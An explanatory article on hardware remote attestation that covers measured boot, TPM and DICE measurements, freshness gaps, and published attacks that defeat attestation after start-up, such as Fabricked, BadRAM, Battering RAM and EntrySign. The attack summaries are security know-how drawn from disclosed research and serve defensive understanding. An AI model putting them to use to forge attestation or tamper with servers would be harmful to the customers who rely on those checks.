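# Boot-time measurement and runtime state in hardware device attestation

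## What does a device attest to, and when is it measured?

In remote attestation, a computing device sends a distant party signed evidence of the firmware (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware) and settings it runs, so that the party can decide whether to trust it. The party might be deciding whether to admit a laptop to an office network, or whether to release the key that decrypts an AI model on a machine someone else owns. Devices compute most of this evidence while they start up, but the other party relies on it later, sometimes by weeks, and the device may have changed in between.

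Two definitions of attestation differ on whether it concerns what a device is running now or measurements it stored earlier. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes many of the relevant standards, takes the first view. It describes a process for establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and is running known software without unauthorized modifications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a definition that Smith (2024) quotes, describes signing measurements stored in hardware, then checking the signature and the measurements. The two definitions are equivalent only while the stored measurements still describe the device.

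### The parties and what passes between them

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or settings, or a plain reported value such as a version number. A hash function, written H below, turns an input of any length into a short string. Changing one bit of the input produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different input with the same hash. Comparing two short hashes can therefore replace comparing two full copies of the firmware.

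*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334, gives the standard names for the parties. It is an informational publication of the Internet Engineering Task Force that describes roles and messages without fixing a protocol. The device is the attester, and it produces evidence in the form of a signed attestation report of its measurements. The verifier judges that evidence against reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware or settings should produce. The relying party acts on the verifier's result.

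Suppose a company wants to run a confidential AI model on a rented accelerator, a chip built for AI work. The accelerator is the attester. The relying party is the company's key server, which holds the key to the encrypted model, and the verifier is a checking service the company trusts. The chip's manufacturer typically fills two further roles in RFC 9334. As the reference value provider, it publishes the hashes of its approved firmware, and as the endorser, it vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably. One organisation may hold several roles, and a small operator might well run the verifier and the key server on the same machine.

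A verifier may accept any hash in an approved set, or any version number within a range, rather than requiring a match with a single value.

Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the security documentation of an open-source verification tool, distinguishes the environment inside a device that takes measurements from the one that certifies them. On an ordinary server, the firmware takes the measurements and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small separate chip with its own signing key, certifies them. The TPM signs a digest of the values that other components have sent it, but does not inspect the server's memory itself.

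### One measured boot, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with three pieces of software: start-up code in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader, and an operating system kernel. In a process called measured boot, each piece measures the next before running it.

1. At power-on the processor runs the ROM code, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The ROM code reads the bootloader from storage, computes its hash and records the result where the bootloader cannot alter it. Only then does it start the bootloader.
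3. The bootloader chooses a kernel, hashes it, records that hash and hands over control.
4. The kernel may go on to measure applications in the same way, or the chain may stop there.

The design depends on measuring each component before it runs. A malicious bootloader could misreport everything it does once it is running, but by then the ROM code has already recorded its hash. The ROM code is the first link in the chain, so nothing on the device measures it, and the verifier relies on the endorser's claims about it. RFC 9334 uses the term "root of trust" for such components, which others vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them.

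A TPM stores the measurements in special registers that software cannot simply overwrite. The only way to change such a register, short of restarting the machine, is an operation named extend:

`new = H(old || measurement)`

The symbol || joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero and the device measures a bootloader and then a kernel, the final value is H(H(0 || bootloader hash) || kernel hash). This one short value depends on every measurement and their order. Software that runs later can add an entry but cannot remove one, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a chosen value. Keylime notes that restarting the system clears the registers.

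The firmware also keeps a readable log of what it measured. When a verifier asks for a report, the TPM signs the register values, and the device sends them with the log. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the chain of hashes from the log and confirms that the result matches the signed register value. A match shows that the log contains the same measurements the TPM received. The verifier then compares the log entries with its reference values. The TPM cannot check whether the entries are accurate, so their accuracy depends on the firmware that wrote them.

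### Keys that depend on what the device booted

Many smaller chips have no TPM. For these the Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which puts the measurements into the device's keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes the initial step. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique device secret. At every reset the DICE hardware or fixed code hashes the first piece of code due to run, and combines the two:

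`first derived secret = HMAC(device secret, H(first code))`

HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key, so nobody can recover the device secret from the output. The specification also allows a plain hash of the two values joined together, but HMAC protects the device secret better. DICE then blocks access to the device secret, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes the derived secret to the code it just measured.

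Later layers repeat the step. As Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* explains, each one uses the current derived secret where the initial step used the device secret. With HMAC, that gives:

`next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next layer's code))`

The hash can cover settings as well as code. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, each layer in this scheme measures the next layer, certifies it, and clears its own secret and private key before the next layer starts. Each layer's signing key is derived from its secret, and the layer below issues a certificate that ties that key to the measurements. A verifier follows the certificates up from the manufacturer, reading the measurements along the way.

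The key therefore works as a kind of measurement. If an attacker replaces the bootloader in storage, the next boot produces a different hash, and therefore a different secret and key, so the malicious code never receives the old key. A legitimate security patch also changes the key.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard set of messages that a component uses to prove its identity and report its measurements. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) bases its requirements for server parts on SPDM. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes Caliptra as an open-source root of trust designed to be built into datacenter chips. It stores measurements of the code and configuration the chip boots and reports them with a signature.

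### Three moments and the gap between them

Everything described so far happens at start-up, apart from the signing. An attestation has three moments worth keeping apart:

- measurement, when the device computes the hash;
- signing, when the device puts that hash into a report;
- reliance, when someone acts on the report, for example by releasing a key.

The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between measurement and reliance, during which the thing measured can change. The name comes from a class of software flaw in which a program checks a condition and acts on it after it has stopped being true. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues applied the idea to TPMs in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*. They observed that a register reflects code and data at the time of measurement, but verifiers tend to read it as describing the machine at the time of signing. In their account, the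 design gives guarantees about software as it loads and assumes that the software then stays the same in memory. They demonstrated that an attacker with enough privileges can break that assumption.

The gap has two parts:

`reliance − measurement = (signing − measurement) + (reliance − signing)`

A verifier can limit the time since signing by sending the device an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, which the device must include in its signed report. If the report contains the right nonce, the device must have signed it after the verifier chose the nonce, so it cannot be a replay of an earlier report. However, the nonce does not limit the time between measurement and signing.

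Suppose an accelerator boots at 09:00 and hashes its firmware, which is the approved version. At 11:00 an attacker alters that firmware in memory. At 12:00, before the key server sends the model's key, the verifier generates a new random number, and a second later the accelerator signs a report that includes it. The report still contains the hash from 09:00, so the key server releases the key at 12:05.

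| Time | Event | Firmware in memory | Measurement on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Device hashes its firmware and starts it | Approved | Hash of approved version |
| 11:00 | Attacker alters the loaded firmware | Altered | Hash of approved version |
| 12:00 | Device signs a report over a new random number | Altered | Hash of approved version |
| 12:05 | Key server releases the key | Altered | Hash of approved version |

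At noon, every check passes. The signature is valid because the genuine device made it with its genuine signing key. The random number is correct, so the report is fresh, and the hash equals the reference value. The key still goes to a device running altered firmware, because the firmware was measured at 9:00 and altered at 11:00.

No one forged anything in this sequence, and checking the same report more strictly could not have helped. A second accelerator that booted the same firmware at 09:00, and that no one touched afterwards, would send the same measurement at noon, so the measurement cannot distinguish the two devices.

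A device's state can change in the five minutes between signing and reliance. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that such a change is always possible immediately after a device generates a report, and they aim only to keep the interval short enough for the verifier or relying party to accept. Its length depends partly on how the relying party gets the result. In what they call the background-check model, the relying party receives the device's evidence and forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer checks a candidate's references. In the passport model, the device obtains a result from the verifier and may keep it to present later to one or more relying parties. Reusing results saves work but lengthens the interval, so a relying party needs an expiry time and has to stop relying on the result after that.

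### Why the keys stay the same

DICE has the same gap, even though its keys depend on the code. The device derived its secret once, from a hash of the code that it computed at 09:00, just before the code started. That secret was already in place at 11:00. Overwriting the firmware in memory does not cause anything to hash that memory again, so the secret and the signing key stay the same, and the noon signature still verifies. A TPM register likewise changes only when some component sends it a new measurement.

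The device cannot easily repeat the derivation after start-up. The first step needs the device secret, which in a typical design stays unreadable until the next reset, and each later step needs a secret that the previous layer has erased. These precautions stop later software from stealing these secrets.

The Trusted Computing Group's assurance that malware cannot obtain the earlier secret applies to malware that is present when the device hashes its code. Malware that later enters a running layer may be able to obtain that layer's secret. The specification leaves the protection of the derived secret largely to the device maker, and it warns that a leaked secret may let an attacker impersonate the device. Protection varies by chip. Caliptra keeps such secrets in a hardware vault that software cannot read. This should prevent copying, but altered firmware elsewhere on the chip might still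 request signatures through the normal interface.

A restart removes a change that existed only in memory, but the device then hashes the approved code and derives the same secret as before. An attacker who copied that secret earlier can therefore keep using it until the owner installs different firmware or someone revokes the certificate.

### Recent report, recent measurement, complete measurement

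Much of the confusion here arises because people use "fresh" to describe both the report and the measurements inside it. A report is fresh if the device signed it recently, while a measurement is fresh if the device recomputed it from its present state when the verifier asked. A third property, whether the measurements cover everything that matters, is unrelated to time.

*Is the report recent?* This is the easiest to establish. Besides random numbers, Birkholz and colleagues describe signed timestamps, which need a clock the verifier can trust, and epoch identifiers, which a distributor periodically broadcasts to devices and verifiers. Trustworthy clocks are hard to get because many trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a processor that its operator should be unable to read or alter, have to take the time from an outside source.

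*Is the measurement recent?* RFC 9334 states that a device may generate a value long before signing it, such as a value computed at boot and saved until the device has a network connection. It makes the signer responsible for ensuring that such values are still good, but doesn't prescribe how. One remedy is for the device to report the age of each measurement. The verifier then adds that age to the time since it sent the random number and compares the total with a limit. In the example above, the total is just over three hours, so a verifier with a one-hour limit would refuse the key.

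Rejecting measurements more than an hour old has two weaknesses. The verifier has to trust the device to report the age correctly. Age is also poor evidence of change, because the rule would reject any machine that measures only at boot and has been up for more than an hour, including an accelerator that nobody has tampered with. An operator who enforced the rule would have to restart such machines at least hourly or find hardware that can measure itself while running.

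DICE certificates can at least carry a warning that code may have changed since it was measured. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) recommends that evidence include a freshness attribute, defined as the period in which changes could have escaped detection, and leaves verifiers to decide how long a period is acceptable. It also defines a flag named notRuntimeMeasured, which means that the device does not measure the code after loading it into memory. The flag keeps this meaning in the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft released for public review in July. However, the field that holds the flag is optional, and if a report omits it, the verifier cannot tell from the report whether the device measures the code after loading.

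A measurement taken after boot can still be out of date. Linux can hash files as programs open them and extend a TPM register with each result. According to Keylime, the resulting log cannot guarantee a file's current state, since each entry describes the file when it was accessed.

No scheme measures everything that matters. The root of trust is left out by definition. This matters for DICE because some manufacturers can update the DICE code itself, and the Trusted Computing Group specifies that such an update does not change the derived secret, so customers have to trust the update process. Hardware state and configuration are optional inputs to the secret. The Open Compute Project requires the root of trust in a server component to measure at least the lowest layer of firmware and the initial security-relevant data, and relies on each layer of firmware to measure the one above it.

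Caliptra depends on its host in a similar way. The surrounding chip has to send Caliptra measurements of the code and configuration that the chip boots, and Caliptra can report only what it receives. The CHIPS Alliance gives debug access as an example of configuration that should be measured, because it can let an operator read a customer's data unencrypted. An accelerator might rehash its firmware in the same second as it signs its report. If the chip's designers left the debug setting out of the measurements and someone has switched debug access on, the verifier will receive an up-to-date report with a correct firmware hash, but an operator will still be able to read the model.

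## How can measured code or checked settings change afterwards?

In the earlier example, an attacker altered an accelerator's firmware at 11:00, two hours after the device had hashed it. Researchers have made the same kind of change on real computers. They have also defeated start-up checks without changing any measured code, either by rewriting hardware settings that should have been locked or by installing a part that behaves normally until the machine has booted.

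### Code altered in memory

In a 2008 demonstration at Dartmouth College, Bratus and colleagues loaded and measured a small login program on a PC with a TPM, then changed one instruction in the running copy. The change reversed the result of the password check, so the program admitted anyone who typed a wrong password. The TPM's registers still held the hash of the original program.

The operating system had marked the program's code as read-only, but that mark is only data held elsewhere in memory, in page tables that the kernel maintains. The processor's memory-management unit uses these tables to translate a program's addresses into physical locations and to check which pages the program may write to. Anyone who can edit the tables can therefore get round a read-only mark. Bratus and colleagues assumed an attacker who had gained that ability through a kernel flaw. In one version of the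 attack, a second program could write to the memory that held the victim's code through its own page tables. The victim's page tables never changed, so a monitor that watched only those tables would have missed the attack.

When the demonstration ended, the attack software restored the original instruction, so a measurement taken then would have matched the reference value. Periodically rehashing memory can therefore miss a change made and reversed between measurements, a problem for any scheme that inspects a running device.

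Changes made after measurement can undermine key protection as well as attestation reports. A TPM can lock a key and release it only while the registers hold particular values. Bratus and colleagues give the example of a certification authority that locks the private key it uses to sign other parties' digital certificates. Altering the authority's software in memory does not change the registers, so the TPM would still make the key available to the altered software.

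One proposal is to connect the TPM to the memory-management unit, which already handles every memory access by the processor's cores. The unit would interrupt any write or page-table edit that could change measured memory, and the interrupt would trigger an update to the TPM. Rehashing the program at every change would keep the TPM's record current, but it would slow the machine down, and the monitoring would have to continue for as long as the program ran.

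A lower-overhead option is to extend the register once, with a random value, when the first change occurs. The register will then not match its reference value again until the machine restarts. This shows the verifier that something has changed but not what, so a legitimate patch to running code would look the same as an attack.

Modifying a real processor was impractical, so Bratus and colleagues built a prototype in which Xen, a hypervisor (software that runs beneath operating systems and lets several of them share one machine), stood in for the missing hardware. The prototype detected all three of the page-table attacks they tried, and they describe its overhead as almost negligible.

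The prototype had large blind spots, most of which the paper acknowledges. It did not cover writes by network cards and other devices, which can reach memory without going through the processor's page tables. It also could not detect malicious input that makes a program's unmodified code do something harmful, since no measured byte changes. The kernel supplied the list of pages to watch and reported when each program had finished, so an attacker with full control of the kernel could presumably have switched the monitoring off.

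### A file that changes between two reads

The Dartmouth prototype also ignored memory that an operating system discards and later reads back from disk. In 2020, Bohling, Mueller and colleagues exploited that process in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture*. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the Linux feature described earlier, hashes files as programs open them and can refuse to run a program whose hash is wrong.

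IMA reads a whole file to hash it, and Linux reads the file again to run it. The second read usually comes from a copy still in memory, but when memory runs short, Linux drops parts of that copy and later fetches them from the disk as needed, without hashing them again. A malicious disk can supply the approved file for the first read and an altered one afterwards.

To test this, the researchers attached a simulated disk to a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory and measured how much of a test program the disk could replace after IMA had approved it.

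| Size of program | Conditions | Share of the target area replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | Ran at once, with memory to spare | None |
| 768 MiB | Too large to fit in memory | 201,202 of 201,216 pages |
| 64 MiB | Kept running while other software took 1 MiB | None |
| 64 MiB | Kept running while other software took 256 MiB | About 64% |
| 64 MiB | Kept running while other software took 384 MiB | All, or very nearly all |
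| 1 MiB | Ran a second time, after Linux had dropped its cached copy | All |

IMA detected nothing in any of these runs. Its log contained the hash of the approved program, so a remote verifier reading the log would have accepted it. The last row matters most in practice because the program was tiny. The researchers emptied the cache by hand, but a busy machine will eventually evict an idle program from memory anyway. Bohling and colleagues expect small embedded controllers to be more exposed because they have little memory.

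This attacker needs only control of the disk or its firmware, not an account on the machine. Someone could gain that control at the factory, in transit or during maintenance. Bohling and colleagues concede that IMA's original design did not try to cover malicious disks, but argue that IMA should, because other researchers have reprogrammed disk firmware and intelligence agencies have intercepted hardware on its way to customers.

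The direct remedy is to check each part of a file every time it is read from disk. Two Linux features, dm-verity and fs-verity, do this by keeping a tree of hashes over blocks of typically 4,096 bytes, so that Linux can check one block without reading the rest. They work only for read-only data, and neither records its results in a TPM, perhaps because a TPM is too slow to record an entry for every block. These features would stop the machine from running the altered code, but a remote verifier would get weaker evidence than IMA was meant to provide. Authenticated disk encryption would also help, because a malicious disk without the key could not construct an altered file that the operating system would accept.

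### Settings that firmware should have locked

A hash of firmware does not cover the values it later writes into a chip's control registers. Chip designers often protect these values with a lock, a bit that blocks further writes until the next reset. A start-up check of the values stays valid only if they are correct and the lock is on.

On AMD server processors, the second condition could fail undetected. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, ETH Zurich, USENIX Security 2026) used the missing lock to break SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), AMD's trusted execution environment for whole virtual machines. SEV-SNP lets a cloud customer run a virtual machine on a server without trusting the operator who controls the hypervisor.

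SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory and uses a reverse map table to record who owns each page of physical memory. The hardware checks this table on memory accesses and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a protected virtual machine's pages. The Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor, fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. It runs AMD-signed firmware, serves as the root of trust, and signs attestation reports.

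AMD's design treats the motherboard's start-up firmware, UEFI, as outside the trusted computing base and possibly malicious. AMD's processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which routes each request to memory or to a device. The PSP sets and locks the routing rules for memory, but UEFI sets the rules for device addresses, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. UEFI should then send the PSP a command to lock those rules as well.

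Schlüter and colleagues modified the UEFI firmware so that it never requested the lock. The server booted, and SEV-SNP switched on as usual without the PSP checking whether the lock was on. The device rules stayed writable while the operating system was running.

The researchers found a second fault that made writable device rules dangerous. Without it, the rules should have been fairly harmless, since the PSP does no security-critical work through device addresses. When the PSP sent a request to memory, the interconnect looked for a match among the device rules first. A malicious hypervisor could therefore change those rules while the PSP was filling in the reverse map table, so that the PSP's writes never reached memory. The PSP finished without an error, and the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand.

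AMD had anticipated a similar attack. The PSP builds an internal map of memory and devices and uses it to confirm that the reverse map table and other critical structures do not overlap with any device range. But the attacker changed the routing itself, so the PSP relied on routing that no longer matched the map it had checked.

### How Fabricked undermined attestation

The PSP measures a virtual machine once, at launch, and stores the hash in a record in main memory. The record is encrypted, but only the reverse map table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. Researchers who had gained control of the table launched an altered virtual machine and replaced its stored hash with one copied from an approved machine. In every attempt, the PSP then signed a report containing the approved hash.

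This goes further than the accelerator example, where the stored hash was accurate when the device computed it, because here the hash described a different virtual machine. As before, the signature was genuine, and a new random number from the verifier would not have helped.

The same record holds a debug setting. When it is on, the PSP will decrypt the virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor. Attestation reports include the setting, so a customer can refuse a machine that allows debugging. Schlüter and colleagues turned the setting on after the virtual machine had passed attestation. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine could not detect the change. Requesting another report might reveal it, but an attacker who can rewrite the record could presumably restore the old value first.

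Each fault has a proposed fix. Before SEV-SNP starts, the PSP should confirm that the lock is on or set it itself, then rebuild its internal map, since the rules may have changed before the lock took effect. This fix would be enough to stop the attack. The interconnect should also apply memory rules to the PSP's memory requests, as it already does for requests from the main processor cores. Only AMD can tell whether this second fix needs new hardware.

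The researchers reported the problem on 3 August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), a security bulletin published on 14 April, attributes it to a missing lock verification in the PSP's firmware and identifies it as CVE-2025-54510. By then AMD had released fixes for its main server lines.

| Processor series | Fix released | Minimum SEV-SNP version in the attestation report |
|---|---|---|
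| EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, plus a flag for this fix |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |

The bulletin says the flaw affects some products based on Zen 5, AMD's newest server design when the researchers did their work, but the fixes also cover older processors. Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 chip because they had no suitable motherboard for earlier ones. AMD rated the severity as moderate, at 5.9 out of 10, judging that the flaw affects the integrity of guest systems but not their confidentiality. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the debugging attack, which lets a hypervisor read all of a virtual machine's memory.

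The fix comes as a motherboard firmware update that the server's operator has to install, and in this threat model the operator may be the attacker. A customer should therefore configure the verifier to reject any report with a version number lower than the one listed in the table, rather than assume that the operator has installed the update.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, described another attack through the same interconnect, this time on both Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. They found that a hypervisor could move the addresses of certain components inside the chip so that they overlapped with ordinary memory. When the hypervisor then requested a routine memory operation from the PSP, the PSP would write to one of those components. They used this to disable a protection that stops devices from reading and writing virtual machines' memory, and again forged attestation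 and enabled debugging. AMD (2026) traces one of the two vulnerabilities involved, CVE-2025-61972, to another set of registers that lacked a lock. Two such findings in quick succession suggest that AMD's processors may have more settings that lack a lock. The attestation report does not list these settings, so a verifier cannot use it to check them.

### Hardware that changes its behaviour after start-up

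A processor can inspect software and settings, but it has much less information about the parts attached to it. Every memory module carries a small chip that describes the module, and firmware reads that description at start-up. heise online's *BadRAM* explains that this technique is about 30 years old, and that manufacturers did not properly account for it when they later added elaborate protections for confidential computing.

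*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) showed that an attacker with one-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment can make the module's chip report too large a size. The processor then uses addresses for memory that does not exist, and those addresses lead to locations that already have another address. Two addresses for one location are called aliases. SEV-SNP's reverse map table might protect a page under its proper address while the attacker reaches the same page through an alias. The researchers used aliases to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports.

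Intel's equivalent technologies are Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects parts of a program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects whole virtual machines. Both already blocked the attack by checking for aliases at boot, according to the doctoral thesis of Wilke, one of the BadRAM researchers. AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware updates that validate the module's description during start-up. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed the updates resolved the issue, and that AMD also recommends modules whose description chip is locked against changes.

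A boot-time check works against BadRAM because the memory module's false description is already in place when the machine starts. The check is sufficient only if modules without aliases at boot do not gain them later.

Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham broke that assumption in 2025 with an attack called Battering RAM. For about $50, they built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. During start-up it passes every signal through unchanged, so the processor finds no aliases and the checks succeed. Later the attacker flips a switch, and the interposer starts redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay it, so that the processor receives old contents instead of current ones.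 KU Leuven says the team extracted sensitive information from highly protected servers.

Battering RAM works against SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists third-generation Xeon processors as the only affected Intel platforms. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no firmware update can repair them. A firmware check could run again later, but the attacker could switch the interposer back to normal behaviour while it ran, much as the Dartmouth software restored the original instruction.

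Intel and AMD both replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. However, Intel and AMD market these products to customers who do not want to trust a cloud provider, and the provider's staff can open the server. Intel advised customers to make sure that their machines are physically secure, but customers who rent a server in another company's building must trust that company to secure it.

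Newer memory is also vulnerable. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to read encrypted traffic on DDR5 systems. The attack only reads traffic, so it changes nothing after boot. It still matters for accelerators, because Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs relies on a protected virtual machine on the host processor, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks GPU attestation.

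### What cryptographic memory integrity would add

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but it does not tell the processor whether someone has changed or swapped them. The processor simply decrypts whatever comes back. To detect changes, it would have to store a tag with each piece of data:

`tag = MAC(key, address || data)`

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can compute. The processor calculates the tag when it writes and checks it when it reads. Data that an attacker has altered, or moved from another address, will fail the check. Old data from the same address will still pass, though, provided the attacker returns its old tag too. To rule out replay, the tag also has to cover a counter that goes up with every write:

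`tag = MAC(key, address || counter || data)`

The processor must keep the counters, or a single hash that covers all of them, inside the chip, where an interposer cannot reach them. With both tags and counters, the processor checks every read, so it no longer matters whether the memory worked correctly at boot. This requires extra storage and memory traffic. De Meulemeester and Wilke list strong cryptography as one of two principled defences, but say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. The other is to integrate the memory closely with the processor, which limits the memory's size and makes it harder to change.

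Intel has kept some lower-overhead protections that work while the machine is running. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes one that uses a spare bit in each line of error-correcting memory to mark whether SGX wrote that line. If SGX later reads a line that something else wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. This detects an alias between protected and ordinary memory when someone uses it. It cannot detect an alias between two protected addresses, because SGX wrote both lines and both carry the same mark.

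TDX can also store a 28-bit tag in the same spare bits, which is enough to detect simple aliasing. In its reply to Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a feature of some Xeon processors that encrypts memory under several keys. Separate keys alone would not reveal a replay of a customer's own old data, so a customer worried about interposers should ask whether the processor also checks integrity.

### What each attacker needs

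| Attack | Needed before or during start-up | Needed while the machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth demonstration | Nothing | Ability to edit the kernel's page tables |
| Linux file measurement | Control of the disk or its firmware | Nothing further |
| Fabricked | Control of the motherboard firmware | Control of the hypervisor |
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module | Control of the host's software |
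| Battering RAM | Physical access to fit the interposer | Control of the interposer and the host's software |

More people could carry out the Dartmouth attack than any of the other attacks. An administrator could do it, and so could an outsider who had found a suitable flaw in the kernel. The outsider could attack many machines at once from anywhere in the world.

AMD describes the Fabricked attacker as a local user with administrative privileges, but the researchers also needed modified motherboard firmware, which requires more access than AMD's description implies. Some motherboards start only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so a dishonest administrator could not leave out the lock on those boards. This restriction does not stop whoever writes the firmware, and large cloud providers often use motherboards of their own design.

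Physical attacks have to be repeated on every machine, but they are cheap, and a technician or someone handling the server in transit may have enough time alone with it to carry one out. A cloud provider can have all of these kinds of access, as can a chip's owner who wants to get round a rule about its use. Customers can protect themselves against Fabricked by requiring a minimum firmware version. They have no such check for Battering RAM, because an affected server with an interposer can send the same attestation report as one without.

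## What does attestation show when microcode is loaded after boot?

A routine microcode update, like an interposer, can change how a server behaves after start-up. Microcode is the internal code that controls how a processor carries out its more complex instructions. Intel and AMD regularly issue patches for it, and an administrator can load some of them while the machine is running. A patch can change what an instruction does without changing the software that uses it, so hashes of the firmware, kernel and applications stay the same whichever microcode is running. To check the microcode, a verifier needs separate evidence of it.

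### When a processor gets its patches

A processor has read-only microcode and a small writable memory for patches that override parts of that microcode. Intel introduced this patch memory with the Pentium Pro in 1995, a year after a division error in the original Pentium showed how useful it would be to fix processors already in use.

The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off. As Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* explains, the processor goes back to its factory version at every restart and stays there until something loads a patch again. That can happen at three points:

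1. The BIOS (UEFI on modern machines) loads a patch from its own storage. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* adds that some features, including SGX, need another load late in this stage.
2. The operating system may load a newer patch very early in its own start, before the flaws it fixes can cause trouble.
3. An administrator may load a patch on a running machine, which Linux developers call late loading.

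Loading microcode after boot, known as late loading, is risky. Yu, Petkov and Raj, in *The Linux Microcode Loader*, explain that two threads often share one processor core and its microcode. If one thread loads a patch while the other is partway through an affected instruction, the result is unpredictable. Linux makes the other threads wait, but it cannot block certain urgent interrupts. A patch may also remove a feature that running programs use, and there is no general way to declare a patch safe for late loading. Linux has disabled late loading by default since version 5.19, but Intel (2023) describes loading patches under live workloads as increasingly common.

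### How AMD's reports cover microcode

AMD's SEV-SNP reports include the microcode's security version number as part of the TCB version, a longer value that combines the security version numbers of several components. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists four components for Milan and Genoa, the third and fourth generations of AMD's EPYC server processors: the PSP's bootloader, the PSP's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Newer processors add a fifth, so a verifier has to know the processor family before it can read the value.

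Anyone who holds the signing key can put a false version number in a report. In AMD's designs before SEV-SNP, each chip kept one signing key for life. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how this let an attacker install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and then sign reports for any version. SEV-SNP introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the PSP derives from a secret seed in the chip and from the version numbers.

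Each number runs from 0 to 255. For a component at version v, the chip takes a starting seed and hashes it repeatedly:

`seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the starting seed`

The seed for version 24 takes 231 hashes to compute, and the seed for version 23 takes 232. Anyone with the version 24 seed can hash it once more to get the version 23 seed, but getting the version 24 seed from the version 23 seed would require reversing the hash. According to Shen and Qin, the chip's root seed starts the hash chain for the bootloader. The result is hashed once more to start the chain for the SEV firmware, and the result of that chain starts the chain for the microcode. The final key therefore depends on all the version numbers.

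AMD issues a separate certificate for each chip at each TCB version, which the verifier uses to check the signature. A chip running old microcode should therefore be unable to sign as one running new microcode. However, the microcode's version number is the last input to the signing key's calculation, and the microcode does not perform that calculation, so the guarantee depends on the PSP's firmware reading the number correctly.

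### A minimum version, with no hash of the patch

Since newer firmware can compute older keys, a valid signature for version 24 shows that the chip was at version 24 or later. AMD uses this after an update to let a machine keep signing under its old version until certificates for the new one are available. The scheme is well suited to excluding a known flaw, because a verifier needs only a minimum version to do that.

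The signature does not show which patch is running. Unlike a DICE key, AMD's key changes only when a version number changes. Shen and Qin consider a DICE-like scheme for AMD, in which tampered firmware would produce the wrong keys. The drawback is that a chip could no longer sign for an older version, and AMD could no longer issue several releases under the same version number.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described a fix to the PSP's firmware that left the bootloader's version number unchanged on Milan, so a verifier could not tell from that number alone whether a machine had been fixed. AMD lists a separate flag in the attestation report for this fix. According to Asad and colleagues, the newest report format also records which fixes were active when the virtual machine launched and which are active now.

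### EntrySign

A version number means little if someone other than AMD wrote the microcode. To block such microcode, the processor checks AMD's signature on every patch before accepting it. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that this check was weak on Zen processors. They named the flaw EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161).

In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. Digital signatures normally cover a short hash of the data, so they are only as strong as the hash function. AMD used a message authentication code instead of a proper hash. Such codes protect against people who do not know the key, but every Zen processor needs the same key to check patches, so a leak from one chip weakens the check on all the others. Google's team found the key and showed that an administrator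 could load microcode AMD had not written.

A demonstration patch for Milan and Genoa made the processor's random-number instruction return 4. If a program inside a protected virtual machine relied on this instruction alone to create an encryption key, the server's operator could guess the key, even though every byte of the program would still match its reference value.

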